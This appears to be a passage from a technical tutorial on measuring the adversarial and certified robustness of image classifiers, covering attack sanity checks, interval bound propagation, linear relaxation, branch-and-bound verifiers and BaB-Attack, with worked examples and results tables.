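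In April 2026, the network by Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with 93.68% natural and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. Second was a version of the same network with an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. This version had a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

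The same thing has happened to other additions. The table compares four networks before and after a part was added to each. In the last row, that part is a neural ODE block, which transforms the features by solving a differential equation.

| Added part | Dataset | Without it, AutoAttack | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
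| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

In every row, the addition raised the AutoAttack score by one to five points, and a better attack removed the whole gain. All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the additions made the networks less robust, but no evidence of an improvement remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) relies on the AutoAttack column and still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, at 75.28%. The best known figure is the better one to quote from the leaderboard.

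Agreement between attacks offers some reassurance, but how much depends on how different the attacks are. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares AutoAttack with a newer attack, BETA, on leading RobustBench networks and finds that the two perform equally well. Both rely heavily on gradients, though, so a defence that masks gradients could cause both to miss adversarial examples.

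### Checking the attack

Five checks can expose a weak attack. It makes sense to run them in order, because the first ones are quick and the last can take days of work.

A first check on an attack is to double the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged and needs a longer run. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Plotting the loss for a few images also helps. The loss should mostly rise, and if it jumps around, the step size may be too large or the gradients may be misleading. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on k-winners-take-all for 400 steps instead of 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. If a many-step attack does worse than a single-step one, that also suggests the attack isn't working properly.

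The next step is to repeat the attack from different random starting points. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten. If later restarts break hardly any new images, the starting point matters little, but if they keep breaking more, the reported accuracy is still too high. For the k-winners-take-all network in the AutoAttack table, increasing Square Attack from one run to 30 lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

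The third check is to increase ε until accuracy reaches zero, and accuracy must never rise along the way. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, every ball contains the uniformly grey picture, so accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. At a radius of 1, the ball contains every possible picture, so accuracy must be zero unless the network always gives the same answer. A curve that levels off above these limits means the attack is failing. Testing several radii is now common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, does so with AutoAttack on 1,024 images. An attack that brings accuracy to zero at a large radius may still miss counterexamples at the radius being evaluated.

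The next check is an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, or one that sees only the predicted class. Either has less information than a white-box attack, so it should break fewer images, and very few that the white-box attack missed. If it does better, the gradients are probably masked. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. RobustBench's warning column marks k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE network but not the MeanSparse networks, so the absence of a warning proves little. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that some defences that add noise show none of the usual warning signs, even though their apparent robustness comes from masked gradients.

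The last check is an attack adapted to the defence. The evaluator identifies which part of the network could stop an ordinary attack, then removes that part or replaces it with something smooth when computing gradients. One of the thirteen defences applied an exponential to its scores and then a logarithm. These operations cancel out mathematically but make the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them broke the defence. If the defence is an addition to an existing network, a quick option is to attack the original network and try the resulting pictures on the defended one. This method lowered the neural ODE network's accuracy by seven points.

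If the adapted attack breaks many more images, the earlier figure was an overestimate, and improving the attack may lower it further. If it breaks few or none, the figure is more credible but is still an upper bound, and a branch-and-bound search may still find counterexamples that all these attacks missed. The adversarial accuracy to report is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack tried. Reports should also give each attack's loss, steps, step size and restarts, so that others can repeat the test and try to lower the number.

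## Measuring certified accuracy with a verifier

To certify an image, a verifier has to prove that the margin is positive throughout the ball. With ten classes, it computes lower bounds on nine margins, one for each wrong class, and all nine bounds must be positive.

Most verifiers for image classifiers use interval bound propagation (IBP), linear relaxation, branch-and-bound or a mixture of these. All three rely on the networks' simple structure. A typical network alternates linear layers, which compute weighted sums, with layers of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron with input z outputs max(0, z), so it leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Batch normalization with frozen statistics is also linear.

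A network with a single input is enough to compare the methods. Suppose the original input is 0, the radius is 1 and the margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1

The margin equals 0.5 − x for x below zero and 0.5 + x for x above zero. Its minimum is 0.5, at x = 0, so the input is robust. With thousands of neurons nobody can find the minimum this way, so a verifier has to bound it.

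### Interval bound propagation

IBP starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. In the example:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], so x + 1 lies in [0, 2].
2. ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The margin is at least 1.5 − 2 + 2·0 = −0.5.

The bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify the input. Step 3 combines the highest value of ReLU(x + 1), which requires x = 1, with the lowest value of ReLU(x), which requires x ≤ 0. No single input gives both, but the ranges don't show which input produces which value.

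For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a centre μ and a half-width r:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

Here |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value, so the half-widths add up and never cancel. At a ReLU layer, IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. The full calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so it is practical for every test image.

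Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bound by merging the last linear layer with the margin. Suppose a feature h lies in [0, 1], the "cat" score is 3h + 1 and the "dog" score is 2h. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 4] and [0, 2], which would allow a margin as low as −1. Subtracting the two formulas first gives a margin of h + 1, which is at least 1.

This helps only in the last layer. In the earlier layers the ranges keep widening, and Mao and colleagues cite work in which the error grows exponentially with depth. IBP is therefore usually too loose to be useful on a network that wasn't trained for it. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks to improve their own IBP bounds, the bounds became much tighter.

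### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with two straight lines instead of two constants, so the bounds still depend on the input. CROWN is the best-known family of such methods. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) describe the version in their verifier, MN-BaB, in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*.

The verifier first needs a range [l, u] for the input z of each ReLU neuron, which it can get from IBP or from linear relaxation of the earlier layers. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be active for some pictures in the ball and inactive for others, and the verifier uses the lines

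αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Next, the verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing each neuron's output with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. To keep the result a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the neuron's output has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative.

In the example, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The neuron ReLU(x) is unstable and has the coefficient +2, so the verifier replaces it with αx:

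m(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1) + 2αx = 0.5 + (2α − 1)x

On the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at least 0.5 − |2α − 1|. A slope α of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, no better than IBP. A slope of 0.5 gives 0.5, the exact minimum, and any slope between 0.25 and 0.75 certifies the input. Because every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent without risking a false proof, rounding errors aside.

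*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the upper lines with a small network. The network's output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of two inputs that each range from −2 to 2, and the task is to prove that the output stays above −5. IBP allows both neurons to reach 4 at once, so its lower bound is −8. The upper lines, (s + 4)/2 for ReLU(s) and (4 − s)/2 for ReLU(−s), add up to 4 for every s, which gives a lower bound of −4 and proves the claim.

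For a picture, the backward pass ends with an expression a·x + c, which has one coefficient for each colour value. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball around the original picture x₀ is

L = a·x₀ + c − ε·Σ|aⱼ|

For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces the sum.

Running a backward pass for every neuron to get its range takes a lot of computation. CROWN-IBP is a faster variant that takes the ranges from IBP and uses linear relaxation only for the final output. Its bounds are looser because IBP's ranges are wider, which puts the two lines further apart.

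Even the best slopes can leave the bound too low. Consider a second margin on the same interval:

m(x) = 0.7 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1)

Its true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0.5. At that point the upper line for ReLU(x) equals 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the lower line for ReLU(2x − 1) equals 0 whatever its slope. The bound therefore cannot exceed 0.7 − 0.75 = −0.05. Ferrari and colleagues explain that any method that relaxes each neuron separately has such a limit. MN-BaB adds constraints on groups of neurons, which tighten the bound but don't always close the gap, and the remaining option is then to split the problem.

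### Branch-and-bound

Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier complete verifiers were versions of one algorithm, branch-and-bound. For a ReLU network it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the input is robust.
2. Compute the margin at a promising point. If it is zero or negative, the point is a counterexample and the search is over.
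3. Choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
4. Bound the margin in each case and discard the cases with a positive bound.
5. Continue with the remaining cases until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Step 2 means that the verifier also works as an attack.

With the slope fixed at 0, the initial bound on the first margin is −0.5, so the verifier splits the neuron ReLU(x) at x = 0. When x ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x. When x ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x and the margin is 0.5 + x. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves the input robust and gives the exact minimum, 0.5.

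One split at x = 0 also certifies the second margin, which no slope could certify without a split. For x ≤ 0, both neurons output zero and the margin is 0.7. For x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs x, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives a lower bound of 0.7 − x + 0.5(2x − 1) = 0.2.

A verifier has to enforce the condition that defines each case. In the case x ≤ 0 of the first margin, the formula 0.5 − x would fall to −0.5 at x = 1, which belongs to the other case. One solution, used in β-CROWN and MN-BaB, is to add a multiple of the condition to the bound. If x ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, then βx is never positive, so

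m(x) ≥ 0.5 − x + βx

Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at least 0.5 − |β − 1|, which equals 0.5 when β = 1. The verifier can optimize β the same way it optimizes the slopes.

The number of splits depends on how tight the bounds are. If the verifier used IBP on each half of the first example, the bound would be 0.5 on the left half but still −0.5 on the right. The right half would need further cuts at 0.25 and 0.5, making four pieces in total. Linear relaxation needs two pieces if the slope is poor and one if it is good.

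Those extra cuts divide the input range, while the algorithm above splits neurons. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting effective for small networks with few inputs. For pictures with thousands of colour values, splitting neurons works much better. Bunel and colleagues choose a neuron by quickly estimating how much each split would raise the lower bound. Ferrari and colleagues also consider the computation needed to update the bounds, since a split with a slightly smaller benefit may need much less of it.

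Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks because it can eventually split every unstable neuron. The network is then linear in each remaining case, and the verifier can compute the exact minimum. With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion for n = 30. Completeness is not guaranteed for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because splitting never makes them exactly linear.

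Tjeng and colleagues' verifier encodes the same choices as a mixed-integer program. Each unstable neuron has a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and linear constraints make the neuron's output equal 0 when δ = 0 and equal its input when δ = 1. A general-purpose solver then searches over the values of δ. Bunel and colleagues developed their method partly to see how much faster a solver designed for neural networks could be.

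Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given ball is NP-complete. Branch-and-bound can take exponentially many steps on hard inputs, so its running time in practice depends heavily on how many neurons are unstable. Nobody has proved that every algorithm for the problem needs exponential time, since whether P equals NP is still open.

Mao and colleagues estimated this number for their CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. They ran each network on 50 random points in the ball and counted the neurons that switched on or off, which gives a lower bound. IBP gives an upper bound, because a neuron cannot switch if its IBP range excludes zero. Between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons were unstable in the IBP-trained network, compared with between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The MTL-IBP network therefore has more neurons to split, and IBP also overestimates their number by more.

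### Running the cheap verifiers first

Researchers usually run several verifiers in sequence, so that the slowest one sees only the images that the others could not certify. A typical order is:

1. Remove the images that the network misclassifies without any attack.
2. Run an attack such as PGD and remove the images it breaks.
3. Run IBP on the rest.
4. Run CROWN-IBP on the images that IBP did not certify.
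5. Run a branch-and-bound verifier on whatever is left, with a time limit for each image.

Mao and colleagues use MN-BaB for the last step, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Other common choices are OVAL and α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes α and the multipliers β, and computes bounds on a GPU. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds, and can use mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. It came first in the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

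Maleki, Adibi and colleagues give a formula for the cost of such a cascade. For three verifiers with average times T₁, T₂ and T₃ per image, it is

total time = N₀T₁ + N₁T₂ + N₂T₃

where N₀ is the number of images at the start, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers still uncertified after the first and second verifier.

One experiment tested a two-stage cascade on two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The slow verifier used semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation that needs much more computation, and took an average of 329 minutes per image. On its own it certified 88% of the images for each network. The fast verifier used linear programming and certified 42% of the images for one network and 82% for the other. Running the fast verifier first, and the slow one only on the images left uncertified, reduced the total time by 42% and 82% and kept certified accuracy at 88%. The fast verifier's running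 time is negligible by comparison, so the saving equals the share of images it certifies.

Both networks had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so a verifier that needs more than five hours per image on them is impractical for larger networks. But the running-time formula applies to any set of verifiers. It also implies that a cascade saves little time if the faster verifiers certify almost none of a network's images.

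A cascade can also raise certified accuracy, because each image needs only one valid proof, which any of the verifiers can provide. In another test by Maleki and colleagues, the fast verifier certified 14% of the images and the slow one 22%, while together they certified 36%, so they had no certified images in common. The slow verifier's tighter relaxation should in principle have certified the fast one's images too, but its solver often failed to converge. The cascade also reduced the time from 156 to 72 minutes.

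### The same network under different verifiers

The choice of verifier can change certified accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. Mao and colleagues recorded how many test images each verifier certified for six networks trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. All figures are percentages of the test set. The MN-BaB column gives the result of the full cascade.

| Training | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Adversarial | Natural |
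|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 67.49 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 67.60 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 74.44 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 77.86 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 77.05 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 78.82 |

CROWN-IBP is both a verifier and a training method that uses the verifier's bounds. TAPS trains with IBP in the first part of the network and PGD in the rest. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example, and STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

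The MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 0.62% with IBP, 23.31% with CROWN-IBP and 64.41% with MN-BaB. Using only IBP would greatly understate how much of its robustness can be proved. For the IBP-trained network, switching from IBP to MN-BaB raises certified accuracy only from 54.22% to 55.99%. This network's adversarial accuracy is 56.10%, so an even better verifier could add at most 0.11 percentage points.

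Changing the verifier from IBP to MN-BaB also reverses the ranking of all six networks. IBP ranks them in the order of the table, with the IBP-trained network first and MTL-IBP last. The IBP figures are valid lower bounds on true robust accuracy, but they mainly reflect how well each network suits IBP. A network trained with less emphasis on the IBP loss can be more accurate and more robust, but proving its robustness requires a stronger verifier.

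Two strong verifiers may agree closely. Mao and colleagues ran both MN-BaB and OVAL on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and found 15 images at ε = 2/255 and nine at 8/255 that only one of the two certified. A verifier that fails to certify an image has not shown that a counterexample exists, so these results do not contradict each other. The two certified accuracies can differ by at most 0.15 percentage points at 2/255 and 0.09 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues decided that running both verifiers was not worth the much longer computing time.

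That agreement on networks trained to be certified doesn't extend to all networks. Ferrari and colleagues tested three verifiers on ResNet8-A, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 83% natural accuracy, at ε = 1/255. ERAN certified 11% of the images, β-CROWN 18% and MN-BaB 23%, while the upper bound was 70%. They used only 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but each verifier left about half of the images or more undecided.

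The newest verifier is not always the best. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.12, ERAN, which relies on mixed-integer programming, certified 73.2% of 1,000 images. This matched the upper bound, so no verifier could have done better. OVAL, β-CROWN and MN-BaB certified between 69.8% and 71.6%. For a new kind of network, it makes sense to try several verifiers on a small sample before choosing one for the full test.

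### Time limits

If a complete verifier runs out of time on an image, that image stays undecided. True robust accuracy can therefore exceed certified accuracy by up to the share of images that timed out.

Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracies and timeouts for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons in each layer. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The last column of the table is the sum of the certified accuracy and the timeouts.

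| Dataset and radius | Network | Natural | Certified | Timed out | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
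| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's. This doesn't show that CNN-7 is more robust, because the wide network's range of possible robust accuracy extends both lower and higher. The wide network has fewer known failures, misclassifying 25.39% of the images either before an attack or at a counterexample, compared with 27.38% for CNN-7. If about 40% of the wide network's timed-out images turned out to be robust, its true robust accuracy would reach CNN-7's certified accuracy.

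The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the order by true robust accuracy is unknown in all three. The certified figures still show how many images α,β-CROWN can prove robust within 1,000 seconds, so someone who needs a proof for each image may reasonably prefer CNN-7 on those figures alone.

Timeouts also use a lot of computing time without giving an answer. The 2,994 timeouts, 4.99% of the 60,000 runs, took 1,000 seconds each, or almost 35 days in total. Certifying Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took about 75 hours on a single GPU, compared with ten hours for training.

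The 2026 competition included a benchmark drawn from these six networks. For each network, the organizers chose two images that α,β-CROWN had decided within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. The competition allows at most six hours per benchmark, or an average of six minutes for each of the 60 images.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved out of 60 |
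|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The 63% solved by α,β-CROWN is not a certified accuracy, because it includes counterexamples and because 30% of the selected images had timed out earlier, compared with 5% in the full test. The benchmark is useful for comparing verifiers on hard images, where they differ far more than MN-BaB and OVAL did on the full CIFAR-10 test set. For example, PyRAT found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but less than a quarter as many proofs.

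A longer time limit can only add proofs and counterexamples, as long as the verifier and its settings stay the same. A faster GPU has a similar effect, so reporting a time limit of "1,000 seconds" is incomplete without the hardware. If researchers also save the time taken for each image, they can work out the certified accuracy for any shorter limit without running the verifier again, and check whether the ranking of their networks depends on the limit.

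When the verifier times out on nearly every image, a full test may be impractical. For Mao and colleagues' PGD-trained network at 2/255, verifying the 7,241 images it still classified correctly under attack could have taken 84 days. Their estimate of its certified accuracy, about zero, is based on only ten images.

That is weak evidence, because even if the ten had been a random sample, a certified accuracy of 26% would produce no certificates about one time in twenty. A random sample of 200 images would take at most 56 hours. If the verifier certified none of them, the same calculation would put the upper limit on certified accuracy at about 1.5%.

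## Using a complete verifier as an attack

A branch-and-bound run that finishes covers the whole ball, so it finds a counterexample if one exists, even when every gradient attack has missed it.

### From a case to a counterexample

Once the search has fixed every neuron as active or inactive, the margin is linear in the pixel values, and each neuron's state adds one linear condition on them. A linear-programming solver can then find the exact minimum of the margin. If that minimum is zero or negative, the image that attains it is a counterexample.

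A full search of this kind cannot miss a counterexample, because every picture in the ball makes each neuron either active or inactive and so belongs to one of the cases. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call this a search in activation space in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. There are finitely many patterns of active neurons, though possibly very many. PGD instead searches the input space, which is continuous and has thousands of dimensions, so it can't be searched systematically.

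Verifiers seldom need to fix every neuron before they find a counterexample. At each stage, the bound a·x + c from linear relaxation is lowest at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where each pixel with a positive coefficient is lowered by ε and each pixel with a negative one is raised by ε. Ferrari and colleagues designed MN-BaB to run that corner through the real network. If the real margin is negative, the corner is a counterexample and the search ends. The corner counts even if it violates the conditions of the current case, because it still lies in the ball.

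The verifier must run each candidate through the real network because the relaxed margin may be far too low. The previous section used the margin 0.7 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x − 1) on the interval from −1 to 1, where the true minimum is 0.2. With a slope of 0 for the second neuron, the lower bound on the margin is 0.2 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1. The real margin there is 0.7, so x = 1 is not an adversarial example and the verifier has to split further.

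A verifier needs a positive bound in every case to complete a proof, but it can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. The order of the cases therefore matters much more for an attack than for a proof. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) replaces the usual first-come, first-served order with one that starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is no counterexample, the reordering loses little time. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same idea using Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising cases and rarely visited ones.

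When the search finishes on every image, adversarial, certified and true robust accuracy are equal. In the hundred-image example, deciding the last open image would put all three at either 64% or 65%.

### A counterexample that gradients miss

A network with one input shows how PGD can fail where branch-and-bound succeeds. The original input is x = 0, the radius is 1 and the margin is

m(x) = 0.5 − 0.4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(−x − 0.9), for x from −1 to 1

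The margin at the original input is 0.5. PGD tries to lower it by following the slope, and the result depends entirely on the starting point:

| Starting point | Share of the interval | Margin near the start | Where PGD ends | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 50% | 0.5 − 0.4x | x = 1 | 0.1 |
| between −0.9 and 0 | 45% | 0.5 | where it started | 0.5 |
| below −0.9 | 5% | 5.9 + 6x | x = −1 | −0.1 |

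Only the last row leads to a counterexample. Ten random restarts find it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and reaching 95% takes 59 restarts. More steps don't help, because the slope is zero on the flat stretch and leads away from the counterexample for positive x.

Restarts become much less effective as the number of pixels grows. If an attack had to start in a particular 5% of the range for each of three pixels, one start would succeed 0.0125% of the time, and 500 restarts would succeed about 6% of the time.

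Branch-and-bound needs one split. The input of the second neuron, −x − 0.9, ranges from −1.9 to 0.1, so the neuron is unstable and gives two cases:

- If it is inactive, x is at least −0.9 and the margin is 0.5 − 0.4·ReLU(x), which never falls below 0.1. This case contains no counterexample.
- If it is active, x is at most −0.9 and the margin is 5.9 + 6x. The minimum is −0.1, at x = −1, and running the network there confirms the counterexample.

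Linear relaxation finds x = −1 even without the split, because replacing both neurons with their upper lines gives the lower bound 0.1x, which is also lowest at that point.

The flat stretch is a different problem from the faulty gradients that many attack papers address. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trace some overestimates of robustness to numerical errors in gradients near zero and to points where the network has no derivative, and they correct for both. In the example, the computed gradient is already accurate, so these corrections would not change it.

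Tjeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. They used their complete verifier to measure how far each MNIST image was from its nearest counterexample, then ran PGD from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the counterexample was close, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. In the example, the nearest counterexample is at about x = −0.983, just inside the ball. With a radius of 1.1 instead of 1, about 9% of starts would succeed, and ten restarts would find a counterexample 61% of the time.

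They also point out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many counterexamples as possible near the edge of the ball. The network would then look robust to PGD without being robust.

### What PGD missed on fully decided networks

Researchers can measure how many counterexamples an attack misses only on networks for which a complete verifier has decided every image. Tjeng and colleagues had five such cases on MNIST. In the one described earlier, at ε = 0.1, PGD overestimated the true robust accuracy by 0.27 points. The table gives the other four, as percentages of test images. The certified training here used bounds from linear programming.

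| Training | ε | Natural | Under PGD | True robust | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 95.98 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |

At ε = 0.4, counterexamples existed for 22.85% of all test images that the network classified correctly, and PGD missed 43% of these. Certified training therefore does not guarantee that a simple gradient attack will be accurate. However, these experiments predate AutoAttack, and a stronger attack might have missed far fewer.

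### BaB-Attack

Ordinary verifiers are not ideal as attacks. They usually split the case with the worst bound first, which produces many cases with few fixed neurons, whereas a counterexample may appear only after many neurons have been fixed. Zhang and colleagues designed BaB-Attack to get there faster:

1. Run PGD from many random starts and keep the near misses, which are pictures with a small but positive margin.
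2. Split several neurons at once and compute a lower bound for each resulting case with α,β-CROWN. Discard the cases with positive bounds.
3. Choose a limited number of the remaining cases at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them further. This is called beam search.
4. Pass the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver. To make its task smaller, also fix the neurons that have the same state in nearly all the near misses.
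5. Meanwhile, search around individual near misses. Keep most neurons in the state they have there, free those on which the near misses disagree, and let the solver minimize the margin.

Beam search runs on GPUs and the search around near misses runs on CPUs, so the two can work in parallel. Any better near misses that either search finds go back into the collection.

BaB-Attack gains speed by skipping cases, so it is not a complete verifier, and its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Zhang and colleagues note that the beam search would become complete if it returned to the skipped cases, but this would often take too much time and memory to be feasible.

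They tested it on images that had resisted everything else. For each of six adversarially trained networks, they ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD on the 10,000 test images, using 1,000 steps and 500 restarts for each version. They then removed the images that α,β-CROWN could prove robust. The table shows how many of the remaining images each method broke within an hour per image:

| Network | ε | Undecided images | Broken by a mixed-integer solver | Broken by BaB-Attack |
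|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |
| All six | | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

BaB-Attack broke 43% of the undecided images for network A but under 3% overall. These rates are low, but the images were chosen because strong attacks had already failed on them. Six other attacks did worse. Square Attack, with many more steps than usual, broke seven images. The other five, including AutoAttack with settings that required more compute, broke at most two each.

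Adversarial accuracy fell only slightly, with the largest drop, 0.32 points, for network B. For network F, the range for true robust accuracy narrowed only from 9.00–21.07% to 9.00–20.81%. Nobody knows how many of the images still undecided have counterexamples, so the low success rate does not show that most of them are robust.

Most of BaB-Attack's advantage on network B came from the search around near misses. It found adversarial examples for 32 images with that step and 10 without it. Gradient attacks supply the first near misses, so the two kinds of search work better together than either does alone.

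Successful searches took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the mixed-integer solver. Most of the gradient attacks took less than a second per image, so it makes sense to run them first. Zhang and colleagues have built BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN.

### Why the search can finish on certified networks

Branch-and-bound has to split only unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues tested six certified CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, and at most 3.42% of the neurons in each network were unstable.

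Even a small share of unstable neurons can leave an enormous number of possible cases. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same 4,804 ReLU neurons at ε = 0.1. The network with certified training had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image, which allows up to 2¹²¹ cases. The verifier still decided every image, taking 3.5 seconds on average, because the bounds were so tight that more than 95% of the images needed no splits. The adversarially trained network had an average of 546 unstable neurons, and the verifier took 136 seconds per image and left 3% undecided.

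The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to whether the verifier will finish than the training method is. In the same study, the verifier also decided every image for an adversarially trained network with only 400 neurons, 55 of them unstable. It timed out on 16% of the images for a network whose certified training used semidefinite programming, because 298 of that network's 500 neurons were unstable. Even for that network, it found counterexamples for 2.85% of the test images that PGD had failed to break.

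Tjeng and colleagues made this last network easier to search by setting its smallest weights to zero. Removing 80% of the weights in one layer and 25% in the other reduced timeouts from 16% to 3% and lowered natural accuracy by only 0.04 points. The proofs and counterexamples then apply to the pruned network, so anyone who uses this method has to deploy that network and measure its natural accuracy again.

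On larger adversarially trained networks, the search often runs out of time. Splitting a neuron removes only that neuron's relaxation error, as *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes. If hundreds of other neurons remain unstable, the bound barely improves, and the corner derived from it may be far from any counterexample.

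The difficulty of the search also depends on the strength of the adversarial training. Ferrari and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture on 100 images at ε = 1/255. They trained one on 8-step attacks with a radius of 4/255 and the other on 20-step attacks with a radius of 8/255. MN-BaB left 20 images undecided for the first network but only four for the second.

### How much branch-and-bound adds to AutoAttack

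Mao and colleagues used PGD and MN-BaB's branch-and-bound to attack networks with certified training, and AutoAttack to attack adversarially trained ones. They describe the two approaches as similar in strength, with branch-and-bound slightly stronger on certified networks because it is complete.

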